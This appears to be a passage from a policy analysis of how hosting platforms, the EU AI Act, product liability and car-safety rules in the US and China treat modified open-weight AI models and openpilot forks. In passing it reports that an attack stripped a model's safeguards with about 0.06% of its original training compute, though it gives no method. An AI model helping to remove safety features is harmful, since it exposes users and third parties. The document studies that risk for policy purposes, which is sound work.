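Hosting platforms can refuse to distribute modified models. Tse and colleagues regard these platforms and the businesses that deploy models as the main places left to control access after a release. Refusing a model burdens the platform more than the builder, who only has to find another host.

In 2022 Hugging Face blocked downloads of GPT-4chan, a language model trained on posts from an extremist section of 4chan. By then people had downloaded it more than 1,000 times. In 2025 the image-model site Civitai banned models made to imitate real people, and 404 Media reported that users had moved more than 5,000 of them to Hugging Face. A takedown makes a model harder to find, which may be enough to stop casual users, but existing copies continue to work.

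Platforms also have trouble recognising what they host. A publisher can hide a watermark in a model's weights, but fine-tuning, compressing or merging the model can make the watermark undetectable. Other methods infer a model's ancestry by comparing its weights with those of other models. Casper and colleagues estimate that mapping a site the size of Hugging Face this way would take millions of comparisons, and thousands of new models may arrive each day. For now, a platform can more easily remove a model advertised as uncensored than one described as a writing assistant.

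### European rules for modified models

Law can discourage people from removing safety features even if they don't care about a publisher's name or services. The EU AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to keep technical documentation, give information to companies that build on their models, follow a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. Developers of free and open-source models are exempt from the first two duties.

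Under guidelines that the European Commission published in July 2025, a model doesn't qualify for the exemption as open source if its licence restricts who may use it commercially. Kimi K3 probably wouldn't qualify, because large companies have to negotiate separate terms. The exemption also doesn't cover models with "systemic risk", whose developers must test them for dangerous abilities, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft, though protecting against theft makes little sense once anyone can download the weights.

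The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 calculations, which is a poor guide to danger. By DeepSeek's figures, the base model for R1 had 37 billion parameters active at a time and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. At the usual estimate of six calculations per parameter per token, that comes to 3.3 × 10^24, about a third of the threshold, yet R1 alarmed the industry. A model below the threshold is presumed not to pose systemic risk unless the Commission decides to designate it. Under the Act's timetable, the Commission's power to fine developers began in August 2026, and models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

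Someone who modifies a model can take on a provider's duties too. Tse and colleagues summarise the test as whether the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. As a rough rule, the Commission's guidelines count a modification as significant if it used more than a third of the computing that trained the original.

Removing safeguards takes far less computing than the one-third threshold. The attack on O'Brien and colleagues' models used 305 million tokens, compared with 550 billion in the original training run, or about 0.06% as much computing. It would have had to be 600 times as long to reach a third. A rule based on computing therefore covers a company that nearly rebuilds a model but not one that makes it dangerous with a little further training. The Commission could still apply the general test to such a case, since the fraction is only a guide,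 but a modifier who reads the guidelines would reasonably expect the Commission not to act.

Liability law may do more to preserve safety features. The EU withdrew a proposed AI liability directive, and in Jahangir (2026), *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, the Italian MEP Brando Benifei discusses the gaps this left, including the difficulty of assigning responsibility along the chain from developer to user. But a revised directive on defective products, which EU countries must apply from 9 December 2026, covers software. It exempts volunteers who publish free code outside any business, but not companies that build that code into their products. Anyone who substantially modifies a product and then puts it on the market counts as its manufacturer.

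A company that sells cars or devices with a modified driving system could then have to pay for the resulting injuries if it removes driver monitoring. This gives the company a financial reason to keep the feature even if customers dislike it. The directive would do little about a model that helps a criminal, because a court might find that the crime caused the harm rather than a defect in the product.

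### Who is responsible for a modified car?

American law gives NHTSA authority over motor vehicle equipment, which includes original parts, accessories and additions. In guidance from 2016, the agency said this covers software, including updates sold after the car itself. If NHTSA finds a safety defect, it can order the manufacturer to notify owners and fix the problem for free.

A recall works for comma.ai, which sells a device and can correct the official version of openpilot. It is unclear how a recall would work for a fork. NHTSA would have to show that a volunteer who posts code on GitHub is an equipment manufacturer, and the volunteer might live in another country or have no money for a recall. An order to comma.ai could cover the devices but not the code that people had copied.

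A separate rule bars manufacturers, dealers, rental companies and repair businesses from knowingly disabling equipment that a car needs to meet a federal safety standard. The rule doesn't apply to owners working on their own cars, and openpilot's users usually install forks themselves. It also doesn't cover driver monitoring, because no federal standard requires it. NHTSA adopted a standard for automatic emergency braking in 2024, which most new cars must meet by September 2029. A garage that disabled emergency braking on one of those cars would then be breaking the law, but an owner who disabled it by installing a fork would not.

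China's main rules for driving software also focus on carmakers. In February 2025 the industry ministry and the market regulator told carmakers to register software updates with the authorities before sending them to cars. This duty doesn't cover a fork that a driver downloads, because the fork doesn't come from the carmaker. For open-weight models, the Chinese standards committee TC260 recommends that developers and open-source communities agree on shared rules, specify prohibited uses and tell users about their security responsibilities. Tse and colleagues cite this advice approvingly, but it is guidance and sets no penalty for removing safeguards.

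### Whom would new duties bind?

The US Congress is considering three bills on the most capable AI models. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), all three would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. The MONITOR Act would require approval before any advanced model is released. The SAFE AI Act would put government testers inside AI companies and set binding safety standards, though most of its measures would take effect only after 18 months.

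The power to block a release matters most for open models, because nobody can recall the weights once they are published. The SAFE AI Act would also make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against other people. As Hashim and colleagues describe it, this rule fits a case where an AI agent damages a stranger's computer by mistake better than one where a user has deliberately removed a model's safeguards.

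Supporters of open models fear that such duties would protect large companies from competition. Bolt (2026), in *Big AI’s Regulatory Push Has a Second Target*, a commentary on the conservative site Townhall, accuses the big AI companies of seeking regulation to hold back open-source rivals. The suspicion is understandable. OpenAI and Google signed Nvidia's public letter defending open weights only after their absence had attracted attention, and Anthropic, which had released no open-weight models, didn't sign, according to Techdirt. Dille (2026) reports in *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models* that the Business Software Alliance has also asked lawmakers to preserve access to open models, which it says lower costs across many industries.

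The economic argument doesn't depend on anybody's motives. If testing and auditing a model cost $10 million, that would be about 3% of a year's revenue for Moonshot and 0.02% for Anthropic, at their mid-2026 rates. Some duties, such as monitoring every user, would be impossible for an open publisher to meet however much it spent, so a law that imposed them would amount to a ban on open release. A size threshold protects hobbyists and most start-ups from these costs, but not a company like Moonshot that is small only by comparison with its rivals.

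Critics of voluntary safety measures reply that the problem is developers who want to attract customers with fewer refusals, not careful publishers. Most risk management in AI is still voluntary, as Bengio and colleagues note, and these developers won't adopt it by choice. In the race model too, a safety floor protects people only if the winner can't remove it. A legal duty at least applies to unwilling developers too.

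An American law might delay only American releases, but most of the capable open-weight models are Chinese, as Hedlin (2026) points out in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*. Builders could then switch to Qwen or Kimi, and the models they used might be no safer. Hedlin wants the US government to make safer open models a national priority instead. Congress has advanced a bill to promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026). American models aren't automatically safer, but the bill could improve safety if they had safeguards that are harder to remove.

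Export controls have the same difficulty with files that anyone can download. Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that the controls can still work, but only if applied at the right chokepoints.

One compromise is to reward safeguards instead of punishing openness. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* proposes a safe harbour for open weights, which would protect companies from liability if they met set conditions. If those conditions included filtering the training data and testing how dangerous a tampered model could become, a publisher that skipped either one would lose its protection. But if the conditions were easy to meet, the safe harbour would remove one of the few financial reasons a publisher has to be careful.

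Lawmakers could also require businesses that sell products based on modified systems to run the same safety tests on the original and modified versions and keep the results, wherever the original came from. For a chatbot that answers questions about travel bookings, this might take a day or two. A car company would need to do much more, but it already has to test its cars. The requirement would cover an American company using a Chinese model, which a rule for American model developers would miss. It wouldn't apply to someone who runs a modified model at home and sells nothing.
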